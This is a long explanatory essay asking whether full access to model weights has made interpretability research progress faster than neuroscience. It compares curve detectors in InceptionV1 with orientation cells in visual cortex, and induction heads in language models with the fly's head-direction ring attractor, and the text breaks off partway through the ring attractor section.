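# Has full access to the weights made interpretability progress faster than neuroscience?

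## The claim, and how progress in understanding can be measured

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a trained neural network's behaviour by its internal parts and how they interact. Systems neuroscience studies how populations and circuits of nerve cells produce perception, memory and action. The two fields ask similar questions under very different conditions. A researcher with a copy of an artificial network can read every number in it, change any of them and repeat an experiment exactly, which nobody can do with a brain. Some AI researchers have concluded that research on artificial networks ought to advance much faster than research on brains has, while others think neuroscience is still well ahead. Part of the dispute arises because people on both sides rarely say what they count as understanding or what they measure speed against.

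### What researchers can observe

An artificial neural network is a program built from many simple units, usually arranged in layers. People call these units neurons, after nerve cells, though the resemblance is slight. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a fixed function f to the sum. The unit's output, called its activation, is f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ) for inputs x₁ … xₙ and weights w₁ … wₙ. Activations change with every input, while the weights hold what the network has learned and stay the same once training has ended.

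A programmer specifies a neural network's layout and a measure of error, and training sets the weights. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates which change to all the weights would most reduce the error, and gradient descent moves them a small step in that direction. This is repeated many times. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observed that the code for a network that learns to recognise objects fits in fewer than 100 lines, while the trained network contains millions of weights. Students can learn to understand the code in a course, but interpretability researchers are trying to understand the weights.

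Full access to a network means being able to read and change every weight and every activation, on any input, as often as one likes. Companies have it for their own models, and anyone has it for a model whose weights are public. Outsiders lack it for a model they can reach only through a company's interface. The review *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) mentions this limit in its comparison of the two fields.

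Neuroscientists have much less access to the system they study. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, 2023) gives the human brain 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the junctions through which neurons act on one another. Electroencephalography (EEG) picks up electrical activity from outside the skull and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow, so both give only a coarse trace of individual neurons' firing. Electrodes inside the brain can record single neurons, but only a tiny fraction of them. A neuron may also fire differently in two identical trials.

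### The argument that access brings speed

Chris Olah, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, set out the advantages in a short note, *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). Researchers can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs, without noise or fatigue, and can return to the same unchanged neurons later. They know the strength and sign of every connection, whereas even a complete connectome, a map of which nerve cells connect to which, would not show whether a given connection excites or inhibits. Image networks reuse the same weights at many positions in the picture, so there are far fewer distinct neurons to study. Researchers can also start from random noise and adjust an image until it strongly activates a chosen neuron, which shows what causes the neuron to respond as well as what tends to accompany its responses. They can switch off any neuron (an ablation),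 force it on, or edit single connections. Everyone can also study the same network, and Olah and colleagues elsewhere all know the same unit in the image network InceptionV1 as its car detector.

In his note, Olah urged researchers to exploit these advantages as hard as they could if they wanted rapid progress. He said he knew little about neuroscience, and he did not claim that interpretability had already overtaken it.

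In September 2023, the AI researcher Quintin Pope predicted that research on controlling AIs would progress much faster than research on controlling humans, which included parenting, schooling and propaganda. His post, *AI is centralizing by default; let's not make it worse*, was part of the EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate*, a series on whether to pause AI development. Pope argued that AIs make much better research subjects than people. An experimenter can restore an AI to its exact original state after each trial, so one experiment cannot contaminate the next. AIs also cost far less to study and have no legal protection from researchers. Pope's prediction is about shaping behaviour and does not directly address explaining it.

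Nora Belrose, who led interpretability research at the group EleutherAI, made the related "white box" argument in the same debate. On this view, brains are black boxes because almost all of their activity is hidden. Artificial networks are white boxes because people have full read-write access to their internals and can analyse and manipulate them at essentially no cost. Belrose's main example was gradient descent, which nobody can run on an animal's brain.

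### The argument that access has not been enough

Pope and Belrose developed the point in a joint essay, "AI is easy to control". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, replied in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023) that there is a huge gap between having the weights and understanding what goes on in them. He wrote that having the weights is a reason for hope, but that the slow pace of interpretability research undermines that hope. He did not deny the advantages over neuroscience, and thought that people could probably work out what happens inside AIs eventually. But he worried that this knowledge would help people build more capable systems before it helped them make those systems safe.

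Pope replied that Soares had misread the essay. Pope wrote that "white box" had almost nothing to do with mechanistic interpretability. It meant that optimisation methods with access to a system's internals control the system better than methods without it, even when the person using them has no idea how the system works. Pope's argument is therefore largely separate from the dispute over understanding. Gradient descent, the most powerful method that access makes possible, requires no understanding of the network, so a field could become very good at steering networks and still be unable to explain them.

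Yudkowsky and Soares make a harsher comparison in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* They hold that neuroscientists know more about the brains of AI researchers than AI researchers know about their AIs, although neuroscientists cannot read out every neuron and did not build the brains. They attribute this partly to neuroscience being older and better funded, but also take it as a sign that interpretability is hard. Their standard is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Its engineers could have said exactly what each number in it meant and predicted with some confidence what changing that number would do. Yudkowsky and Soares write that interpretability has reached less than a thousandth of that level, though they admit they did not calculate this figure. The standard is reasonable for an engineered artefact, but neuroscience would fail it just as badly,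 so it does not support their ranking of the two fields, for which they offer no measurement.

Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, tried to separate the facts from the labels by proposing two statements that both camps should accept (*Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, 2023). The first is that people can view all of a language model's billions of weights and activations and run gradient descent on it, which they cannot do even with a mouse. The second is that if a model reliably answers "apple" to some prompt, a satisfying explanation of why it did not answer "banana" might take decades of work. The designers of an aeroplane that pitched left in thin air would find the reason far sooner.

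Lillicrap and Kording had raised a more basic doubt four years earlier. They regarded a trained image network as far easier to understand than a brain, because researchers have all the information and can run any experiment. Yet they said that neither they nor anyone they knew felt they understood how such networks work. They suggested that a short description may not exist. Three rules are enough for unbeatable play at tic-tac-toe, but nobody has found a compact set of rules for playing Go well, and a network that recognises thousands of kinds of object must store many arbitrary facts about the world. If they are right, better access can help only up to a point, because the obstacle lies in what the network has learned. They allowed that brains might be easier to understand in some respects, for instance if they are strongly modular.

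### Five yardsticks

Neither field has an agreed test of understanding. *Multilevel Interpretability* says neuroscientists tend to look for prediction, control or a simple description. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey et al., 2025) defines understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal such as finer control. Five measures cover most of what people in either field have proposed, and all five can be applied to both fields.

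The least demanding is *description*, which means saying what a unit responds to. A neuroscientist may report that a cell fires at the sight of faces, and an interpretability researcher may report that a neuron detects dog heads. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, whether in one neuron or across many. Descriptions are easy to get wrong. Olah notes that a supposed dog-head neuron might really respond to an ear, or to fur that parts in a certain way. Many neurons, in networks and in brains, are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One proposed reason in networks is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. A correct description can also concern something the system never uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026)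 cites work on human vision in which experimenters could read an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorised the object. Language models also encode grammatical properties that their task does not require.

*Intervention* is a stricter test. A researcher changes something inside the system, and the behaviour changes as expected. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an example from the research lab Transluce, in which a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, wrongly gave 9.11 as bigger than 9.9. The researchers found that some of the most strongly active positions in the network had earlier responded to text about the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. When they suppressed the activations for dates and verses, the model gave the right answer. Neuroscientists do similar experiments with optogenetics,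 which uses light to switch genetically modified nerve cells on or off.

An effect on behaviour shows that a part matters, but not what it does. Hu and colleagues report that briefly silencing one song region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts singing at once, yet the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The results differ because sudden silencing also upsets circuits downstream. Similarly, when researchers ablate an attention head in a language model, a component that copies information from earlier positions in the text, later components partly make up for the loss, and how much they do so varies with the input. An intervention is good evidence of understanding when the researcher has said beforehand what the part computes and which downstream quantities should change. Retraining a network by gradient descent until it behaves better does not meet this condition.

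To measure *prediction*, researchers fit a model to a system's responses to some inputs and test it on others. The usual score is variance explained, the share of the variation in a signal that the model accounts for. If a is the true activation, â the predicted one and ā the average, the score is 1 − Σ(a − â)² / Σ(a − ā)². A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always guesses the average scores 0. Neuroscientists have used predictive models for decades. *Multilevel Interpretability* found them comparatively rare in work on artificial networks, although they would show how much activity the known features leave unexplained. A high score is evidence of understanding only to the extent that people can understand the model that produced it. Anyone can predict a network's activations perfectly by running the network, and neuroscientists get some of their predictions of visual cortex from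 artificial networks that are themselves poorly understood.

*Reconstruction* means building the mechanism by hand. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) describes a classical view that someone who understands a system can take it apart and put it back together or, in the biologist Yuri Lazebnik's word, "fix" it. Lillicrap and Kording ask for a language in which a programmer could write a powerful image network directly, with no training. In practice, researchers attempt reconstruction for a single circuit, a set of connected units that carry out an identifiable computation. Reconstruction is the hardest of the five to pass by accident, since a wrong account will usually produce a machine that does not work. A failure is harder to interpret, because it may mean only that no short account exists.

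The last yardstick, *coverage*, is the share of the system that an account applies to. The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that current methods typically explain only a narrow subset of a model's capabilities, prompts or neurons. Coverage has to be reported with another yardstick, because a field can have rough labels for millions of units without fully explaining any of them. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point about the Transluce work, which attached short summaries to activations throughout a model without establishing the complete meaning of any activation.

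### Three meanings of "faster"

Speed per calendar year is the simplest comparison, and it favours interpretability. In Hu and colleagues' history, neuroscientists proposed around 1970 that single selective cells explain how the brain represents objects, and the studies cited for the shift to populations of cells begin in 1986. Work on image networks went from reports of interpretable single units in 2014 to evidence in 2018 that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its importance, so it took roughly four years where neuroscience took roughly fifteen. But interpretability researchers could read neuroscience's results, and they adopted some of its tools. *Understanding Large Language Models* points out that the linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read information out of a network's activations, is essentially a method that brain-imaging researchers already used.

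Speed per dollar or per researcher measures how much each field learned relative to its effort. A small field that learns less in a year than a large one may still be more productive.

Measuring progress relative to the size of the system can reverse either verdict. Olah counts about 1,000 distinct neurons in the early visual layers of InceptionV1, against about 150 million in V1, the first visual area of the human cortex. An account of 300 neurons would cover 30 per cent of those layers but only 0.0002 per cent of V1. The contrast is somewhat unfair to neuroscience, since many cells in V1 do similar jobs at different places in the visual field. This measure also counts against interpretability, because companies keep replacing their models with larger ones, so researchers can know more each year and still be able to explain a smaller share of the newest model.

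Even if interpretability clearly led on all three measures, that would not show that access to the weights caused the lead, because networks differ from brains in many other ways. An artificial neuron computes a weighted sum, which is much simpler than the complicated chemistry of a living nerve cell. Interpretability also had decades of neuroscience to borrow from when it began. A fairer test would keep the system the same and change only the access. Neuroscientists have come close to running such a test on the small animals whose nervous systems they have mapped in full.

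## Curve detectors in an image network and orientation cells in visual cortex

Interpretability and neuroscience have come closest to studying the same thing in their work on vision. The visual cortex of cats, monkeys and mice contains nerve cells that fire when an edge at a particular angle appears at a particular place in the visual field. Image networks contain units that respond to edges and curves at particular angles. Researchers in both fields wanted to know what these cells and units respond to and which connections make them respond that way.

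### Orientation cells in the brain

Signals from the eye reach the cortex through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. A cell's receptive field is the patch of the visual field where light changes the cell's firing. In a cat's thalamus these fields are roughly round, so the cells respond about equally to an edge at any angle. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported recordings from V1, where the thalamic signals reach the cortex. They used a fine electrode to record one cell at a time in lightly anaesthetised cats while shining spots and slits of light on a screen. Many cells fired strongly to a slit at one angle but hardly at all once it had turned far enough.

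In 1962 Hubel and Wiesel proposed a wiring scheme to explain why these cells respond to edges at particular angles. In their scheme, a "simple" cell receives excitation from several thalamic cells whose round receptive fields lie in a row. A bar of light along the row excites all of them and pushes the simple cell past its firing threshold, while a bar across the row excites only one or two. "Complex" cells, which respond to an edge at the right angle anywhere in a somewhat larger region, collect the outputs of several simple cells. Hubel and Wiesel inferred this wiring from recordings of when cells fired, because they could not see which cells were connected.

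The idea that the arrangement of thalamic inputs creates orientation tuning met serious objections. In 1975 Adam Sillito released a drug that blocks inhibition next to cells in cat cortex, and many of the cells began to respond to a much wider range of angles. This suggested that inhibition within the cortex created the tuning instead. If the thalamic inputs were responsible, tuning should also broaden as contrast rises, because a bright enough bar at the wrong angle should excite one or two thalamic cells so strongly that the cortical cell fires anyway. Gary Sclar and Ralph Freeman found in 1982 that tuning stays about equally narrow. In 1995 two groups, led by David Somers and Rani Ben-Yishai, published simulations in which the thalamus supplied only a weak bias towards one angle and connections among cortical cells sharpened it. The simulated cells had realistic tuning.

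To settle the matter, physiologists had to measure a cell's input as well as its output. David Ferster recorded voltages inside cat cortical cells in 1986 and found that excitation and inhibition were strongest at the same angle, which counts against the idea that inhibition works by suppressing responses to the wrong angles. In 1991 Barbara Chapman, Kathleen Zahs and Michael Stryker silenced ferret cortex with a drug and recorded from the thalamic fibres ending there. The receptive fields of fibres ending near one site tended to line up along the angle to which cells at that site had responded best. Ferster, Sooyoung Chung and Heidi Wheat made the most direct test in 1996. They recorded from inside simple cells while cooling a patch of cat cortex until its cells almost stopped firing, which left the thalamic input working. The remaining input had almost the same tuning as before.

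Ferster's group offered an answer to the contrast problem in 2007: a cell's voltage fluctuates more from trial to trial when contrast is low, which largely cancels the expected broadening. In 2013 Anthony Lien and Massimo Scanziani separated the contributions of the thalamus and cortex in mice by using light to switch on inhibitory cells, which silenced the cortex. The thalamus supplied about a third of the excitation reaching the recorded cells. This input was already tuned, and the cortex amplified it without changing the preferred angle. Hubel and Wiesel were therefore largely right about where the tuning starts, though much of the excitation comes from within the cortex, as their critics had argued. The mouse figure may not apply to cats, since some thalamic cells in mice are selective for orientation.

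### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

InceptionV1 dates from 2014 and sorts photographs into a thousand categories. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) argued that researchers can understand such a network one neuron and one connection at a time, and used curve detectors as its main example. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examined ten of these neurons in a layer called 3b. Each responds most strongly to a curve at a particular orientation, and less as the curve rotates away from it. Nobody designed the neurons to do this; training rewarded the network only for naming what was in the picture.

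*Zoom In* offers seven lines of evidence for curve detectors, four of which don't require knowing the wiring. When researchers adjust an image to maximize one neuron's activation, they get a curve. Photographs that excite the neuron strongly contain curves at the expected angle. Drawn curves excite it too, in some cases to 24 standard deviations above its average. When researchers rotate a photograph that excites one neuron, that neuron gradually stops firing while its neighbour in the family becomes active. The other three come from how earlier layers build the detector, how later layers use it, and whether a handmade copy works.

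Cammarata also sorted more than 800 image patches by hand without seeing how strongly one of the neurons, 3b:379, had responded to them. Nearly all the patches that excited it strongly showed curves, but the neuron is inactive or only weakly active most of the time. When the team weighted each level of activation by how often it occurs, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the neuron's total output. Some of the rest was labelling error. Cammarata had begun to see afterimages from looking at so many curves, and tracing the neuron's inputs revealed faint curves in patches he had marked as unrelated. The 55 per cent is probably an underestimate, but some of the neuron's responses may still be unexplained.

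*Curve Detectors* also reports that barely visible changes in a drawn curve can shift a neuron's activation by several standard deviations. The ten neurons cover the circle of orientations unevenly, leaving two large gaps. These gaps are partly filled by "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two different angles.

The researchers read the circuit from the weights. An earlier curve detector connects to a later one through a five-by-five grid of weights, one for each relative position in the image. When the two detectors share an orientation, the large positive weights trace the curve, so the later detector becomes active when the earlier one has found pieces of curve at those positions. Earlier detectors of the opposite orientation inhibit the later one. The full circuit runs from small edge filters to lines and short curves, and then to the detectors in 3b. Many smaller weights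 remain unexplained.

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this reading in *Curve Circuits* by building the circuit themselves. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter (2021), one of the researchers chose the weights without looking at the original network. A short program filled in about 50,000 weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers. Shah points out that this was manageable because most of the neurons are rotated copies of others, a symmetry that cut the amount to explain by a factor of about 50.

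Across a range of sizes and angles, the handmade neurons respond to drawn curves much as the natural ones do. Colour and texture affect them more than the natural neurons, which are largely insensitive to both. The team also inserted the handmade neurons into InceptionV1. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, wrote in *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems, that this "(mostly)" recovered the original performance. Neither Nanda nor Shah gives a figure, and Nanda lists how much performance a handmade version can recover as an open question. The copy is good evidence that the team understood how the network detects a clean curve, but weaker evidence that they understood how it detects one in a cluttered photograph.

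### Detectors that the first study missed

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) searched for the missing detectors using a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Some of the features matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to curves at angles that no single neuron covered, because the network had spread those detectors over several neurons. One double curve neuron split mainly into two ordinary curve detectors and a remaining double curve detector, which shrank as Gorton made the autoencoder use fewer features at a time. The original team had full access to all these neurons but missed the detectors because they examined neurons one at a time.

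Two years later, in *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) questioned whether separate detectors are the right unit. They trained a method that gives each feature a block of several dimensions instead of a single direction, and one block stayed active for curves at every angle. As a drawn curve turns through a full circle, the block's activation traces a closed loop. They split that loop into Fourier modes, which repeat once, twice, three times and so on per turn. The first three modes account for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variance. The first differs for every direction a curve can face, while the second is the same for a curve and for that curve turned by 180 degrees. On this account, both the neurons and Gorton's features are parts of one continuous representation, and how many curve detectors a researcher finds depends partly on the tool. Fel and colleagues compare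 this representation to the way V1 and V2, the next visual area, represent orientation.

None of this overturns the circuit that the first team read from the weights. But curve detectors are the best-studied family of neurons in any image network, and although the description of them looked nearly complete in 2021, researchers have revised it twice since.

### How the two compare

The two fields have done about equally well at describing what these neurons respond to. Hubel and Wiesel's account of V1 has lasted more than sixty years, although recent recordings in awake macaques suggest that many V1 cells respond to more complex patterns than edges. Researchers tested the curve neurons in more varied ways than a physiologist could test a single cell before losing the recording.

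Interpretability is clearly ahead of neuroscience on intervention. The Circuits team could edit any weight in the network. Physiologists could silence a patch of cortex with cold, a drug or light and measure the remaining activity, but they could not change a chosen connection to a single cell.

Interpretability is also ahead on reconstruction, though a wrong explanation can pass this test more easily than it seems. The 1995 simulations reproduced realistic tuning from a wiring scheme that understated the thalamus's role. Likewise, a handmade curve detector shows that an algorithm can detect curves, not that the network uses it. The case is persuasive because the researchers had also read the same algorithm from the network's weights. Nanda proposes a stricter check called causal scrubbing, in which researchers swap out activations that should not matter if their explanation is right and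 check whether the network's behaviour stays the same.

Neither field predicts neurons' responses very well. The handmade neurons predict responses to clean drawings, but the description of a curve detector doesn't predict the large jumps in response that tiny changes to an image can cause. Models of V1 also leave much of its activity unexplained.

Researchers have closely studied only a small share of the neurons in either system. The ten curve neurons make up about 1 per cent of the 1,056 distinct neurons in InceptionV1's first five layers. The team sorted all 1,056 into families, but spent only a few minutes on many of them. The recordings from inside cortical cells covered a tiny fraction of V1, and physiologists generalised from them by assuming that other cells work the same way.

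The work on curve detectors took much less time than the work on visual cortex. Chris Olah noticed in mid-2018 that the curve neurons formed a family, and the handmade circuit appeared about two and a half years later, in January 2021. Neuroscientists took 34 years to get from Hubel and Wiesel's scheme to the cooling experiment, and 51 to get to the measurements in mice. Even so, the network researchers first thought they would need a week to understand the curve family, and it took them months.

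Comparing the network's curve detectors with V1 may also be too generous to neuroscience. V1's orientation cells correspond most closely to the network's edge filters, while the best-known cells selective for curvature are in V4, a later visual area. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* (2018) tested an image network on 362 shapes first used to study V4 cells in monkeys, and found units with similar tuning. It described how this tuning arises in the brain as still uncertain. Within three years of that paper, researchers had a tested circuit for curves in an image network but still had none for the brain.

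### Neuron counts and a head start

One objection to crediting access to the weights with this lead is that the network is much smaller than visual cortex. Human V1 has about 150,000 cells for every distinct neuron in InceptionV1's early layers. Most of that gap comes from the network's reuse of weights across the image, which *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* estimates often cuts the number of distinct neurons in early vision by a factor of 10,000 or more. Without this reuse, the network would have something like 10 million distinct neurons, too many to inspect by hand.

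This is a strong reason not to attribute the difference in coverage to access. It explains the delay over orientation tuning less well, because that dispute was about the inputs to a single simple cell, which physiologists could not have seen even in a much smaller cortex. It matters more here that information in InceptionV1 passes only forwards, so a curve neuron has no connections from others in its own layer. Physiologists disagreed for decades about whether tuning comes from the previous stage or from neighbouring cells, but that question does not arise in InceptionV1. Even with full access, researchers would have had a harder job if the network had contained connections within a layer.

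The other objection is that the researchers studying the network already knew what to look for. *Zoom In* acknowledges that several of its methods, including drawn stimuli and tuning curves, are classic techniques in visual neuroscience. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) notes that biologists had already found curve detectors in animal cortex, and that one can easily guess how a network would build them from edges. The circuit in InceptionV1 roughly repeats Hubel and Wiesel's scheme one stage later, with simpler detectors lined up along the shape that the next detector responds to.

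The detectors in that paper's title are a partial answer. They respond to fine detail on one side of an image patch and blurry patterns on the other, which helps find the edge of an object against an out-of-focus background. The researchers had not predicted them, and according to Olah and colleagues, all seven lines of evidence apply to them with small changes. So the methods can find something new, at least in early vision, where the features are simple and only a few layers from the image.

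A head start also cannot explain how quickly the Circuits team confirmed its idea. Neuroscientists had a largely correct guess about orientation tuning by 1962, but took more than three decades to test it directly. The Circuits team had a similar guess about curves and could check it against the weights immediately. In these two cases, access helped much more with testing an explanation than with thinking of one.

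## Induction heads and the fly's internal compass

Interpretability researchers and neuroscientists each have a circuit they often cite as one they understand. In language models it is the induction head, which continues a phrase that has already appeared in the text. In neuroscience, one of the best examples is a ring of nerve cells that tracks which way a fruit fly is facing. Both explanations have held up in outline. Neuroscientists had a mathematical model about twenty years before they could watch the circuit at work, whereas interpretability researchers found induction heads by reading weights and have since been working out how much those heads do.

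### How an induction head works

A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers that starts as a code for that token. Attention heads and neurons then add to these numbers, layer by layer.

To copy information forward, an attention head computes three shorter lists from the list at each position: a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight that position i gives to an earlier position j is

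aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ),

leaving out a scaling constant. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and the largest falls where the key best matches the query. Researchers say that the head "attends" to that position. The head adds up the values in proportion to these weights, and the result, after one more multiplication, joins the list at position i.

Given the text "Mrs Potter smiled and Mrs", with one token per word, two attention heads can together predict "Potter". In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it, so at "Potter" it adds a record that the preceding token was "Mrs". In a later layer, the induction head's query at the second "Mrs" encodes the current token, while its keys encode the record of what preceded each position. The best match is therefore at "Potter", the only word so far that followed a "Mrs". The value there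 encodes "Potter", and the head's output raises the score of "Potter" as the next token.

The general rule is A B … A → B. It works for any A and B, even random tokens, so the heads do not depend on phrases memorised in training. It needs two layers because the induction head uses information written by a head in an earlier layer.

Nelson Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found these heads in 2021, in transformers with two layers of attention heads and no layers of neurons. They worked out the explanation from the weights. For the copying step, they multiplied a head's weights into one large table showing how attending to each token changes the score of every possible next token. The table's eigenvalues were positive, a sign that tokens on the whole raise their own scores. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) summarised this analysis in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*,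 but noted that the older model GPT-2 seems to get the same behaviour differently, with the earlier head passing on the position of the previous A and the induction head attending one place further along.

### The claim about in-context learning

Language models predict text better the further into it they get, because they can use what came before. People call this in-context learning, though many use the term to mean few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Olsson and colleagues measured the more general effect by how much easier the 500th token of a text is to predict than the 50th. Their measure is L₅₀ − L₅₀₀, where Lₙ is the average of −log p at the nth token and p is the probability the model gave to the correct token.

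They proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. They suspected that the same kind of circuit could go beyond literal copying and match on similarity, so that an earlier A* B* leads the model from A to B when A* resembles A and B* resembles B.

They examined 34 transformers with between 1 and 40 layers, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning appeared abruptly early in training, typically between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. The measure of in-context learning rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4, at which point the typical probability the model gave the correct token was about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, never got much better at in-context learning.

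Two changes that happen together could share a cause, so the team also intervened. They altered the architecture so that each key could mix in the key from the position before, which lets a single layer do what the two heads do together. With this change, one-layer models did acquire in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it sooner. The team also ran more than 50,000 ablations of individual attention heads. In small models without layers of neurons, almost all the in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads.

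The evidence for large models was much weaker. Olsson and colleagues published no ablations of their full-scale models and had at most about 15 snapshots of each one's training, against 200 for the small models. They could not derive the heads' mechanism from the weights in models with layers of neurons, so they identified induction heads by behaviour. When a string of random tokens is repeated, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and raises that token's score as the next prediction. Some heads in the 13-billion-parameter model met this test and also did more abstract things. One attended to the matching words in a translated sentence. Another, given lines such as "March snake: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the correct category. But these few examples do not show how much of a large model's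 in-context learning comes from such heads.

The team rated their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal in the smallest models, but medium and correlational in large ones. The rival explanation that worried them most was that the abrupt change might be the point at which a model learns to chain heads across layers, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms together. Anthropic had full access to its large models, so causal evidence was missing there because nobody had done the experiments, or could easily do them at that size.

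### What later work changed

Three years later, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) raised the main challenge in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which two other groups had described in 2023 and 2024. To find function-vector heads, a researcher averages a head's output over many prompts that demonstrate one task, such as giving a word's opposite. The researcher then scrambles the answers in the examples, so that they no longer demonstrate the task, and replaces the head's output with the average. If the correct answer becomes more likely, the head's output carries information about the task.

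Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. At first, removing induction heads seemed to damage few-shot learning, as earlier studies had reported. But heads that score highly as one kind tend to score fairly highly as the other. When the researchers left the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads intact, removing induction heads from models above a billion parameters did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still did serious damage. In the 70-million-parameter model the two kinds mattered about equally, so small models were a poor guide to large ones here.

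Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, and on that measure the result was reversed. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the gap more than removing function-vector heads did. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same split in three more models. The 2022 claim is therefore better supported for their measure than for few-shot learning, which is what most people mean by in-context learning.

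Yin and Steinhardt also noticed that many function-vector heads began as induction heads. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 in training, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. The two researchers speculated that models need the simpler induction mechanism before they can develop the function-vector one. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested a closely related idea by training a billion-parameter model that gained nothing from copying. They excluded every token that an induction head could have supplied, about 32 per cent of the total, from the error that training reduces.

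Only one of the resulting model's 128 heads scored above 80 per cent on the matching test, compared with 12 in an ordinary model, and the model's accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66 per cent lower. Yet on 34 few-shot tasks that require a model to produce its own answer, such as naming a country's capital, it scored 19.5 per cent, close to the ordinary model's 20.6. When the researchers also kept the right answer out of the examples, it scored 22.1 per cent against the ordinary model's 15.1. The ability to do these tasks emerged at about the same point in training in both models. Some matching heads survived, and both models were weak at many of the tasks, so induction heads may still contribute, but the results count against the view that few-shot learning depends on their sudden appearance. The experiment reran the model's whole training with one influence removed, and neuroscientists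 have only rough equivalents of that.

Induction heads remain essential for some tasks. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing all of them left models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters performing at chance on artificial token sequences, though a model with 3 billion still did better than chance. Copying can also depend on other components. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that in one small model, removing the layer of neurons beside the top induction head hurt copying more than removing the head.

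Other recent work suggests that the contest between the two kinds of head was partly about what to call them. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) traced how three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters sort sentences into two classes with invented names. A prompt might label complaints "bar" and compliments "foo", then give a new sentence. About twenty heads in the middle layers write the class of each example sentence into the position of its label. At the end of the prompt, about ninety "reader" heads find labels whose recorded class matches the new sentence and copy them. This is the induction algorithm with a sentence's class in place of the token A, much as Olsson and colleagues had guessed. The circuit also has parts they had not described, including a signal that switches the readers on when a label has appeared more than once, and about two dozen heads that work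 against whichever label came last. The account covers two-class sorting with up to twelve examples, and about 60 per cent of the effect of changing a sentence's class passes through the readers.

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) found something similar in arithmetic. When every sum in a prompt's examples is one too high, six heads arranged like an induction circuit apply the "add one" rule to the new sum. These heads also fit the description of function-vector heads. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) inserted function vectors into a model that had to continue abstract patterns such as ABA or ABB. The vectors largely replaced the heads that normally detect the pattern, but the model still needed a separate set of heads to retrieve the right token. Function vectors and match-and-copy heads may often be stages of one process.

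The newer explanation is already changing too. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, found that some candidate function-vector heads push towards the correct answer and others push away from it. Removing the opposing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. Ablating both groups together can hide their effects. In one case these were almost equal and opposite, so the average preference for the right answer hardly changed.

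### The theory of a neural compass

Neuroscientists began with a theory. In 1990 Jeffrey Taube, Robert Muller and James Ranck described cells in the rat brain that each fire when the animal's head points in a particular direction. These cells keep working in total darkness, so the brain must remember a heading and update it as the animal turns. In the mid-1990s William Skaggs and colleagues, and separately Kechen Zhang, published models of a network that could do this, which theorists call a ring attractor.

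The models place neurons around an imaginary circle according to the direction each one prefers. A simple version says that the firing rate rᵢ of a neuron with preferred direction θᵢ changes as

τ drᵢ/dt = −rᵢ + f(Σⱼ w(θᵢ − θⱼ) rⱼ + Iᵢ),

where I is input from outside the ring, τ sets the speed of change and f turns total input into a firing rate. The connection strength w is positive between neurons with similar preferences and negative between neurons with very different ones. Active neurons therefore keep their neighbours active and suppress the rest of the ring. With the right balance, the activity settles into a single bump that lasts after the input has gone. Because w depends only on the difference between two directions, the bump is equally stable anywhere on the ring, and its position can stand for any heading. To update the heading, further neurons that respond to turning push the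 bump clockwise or anticlockwise.

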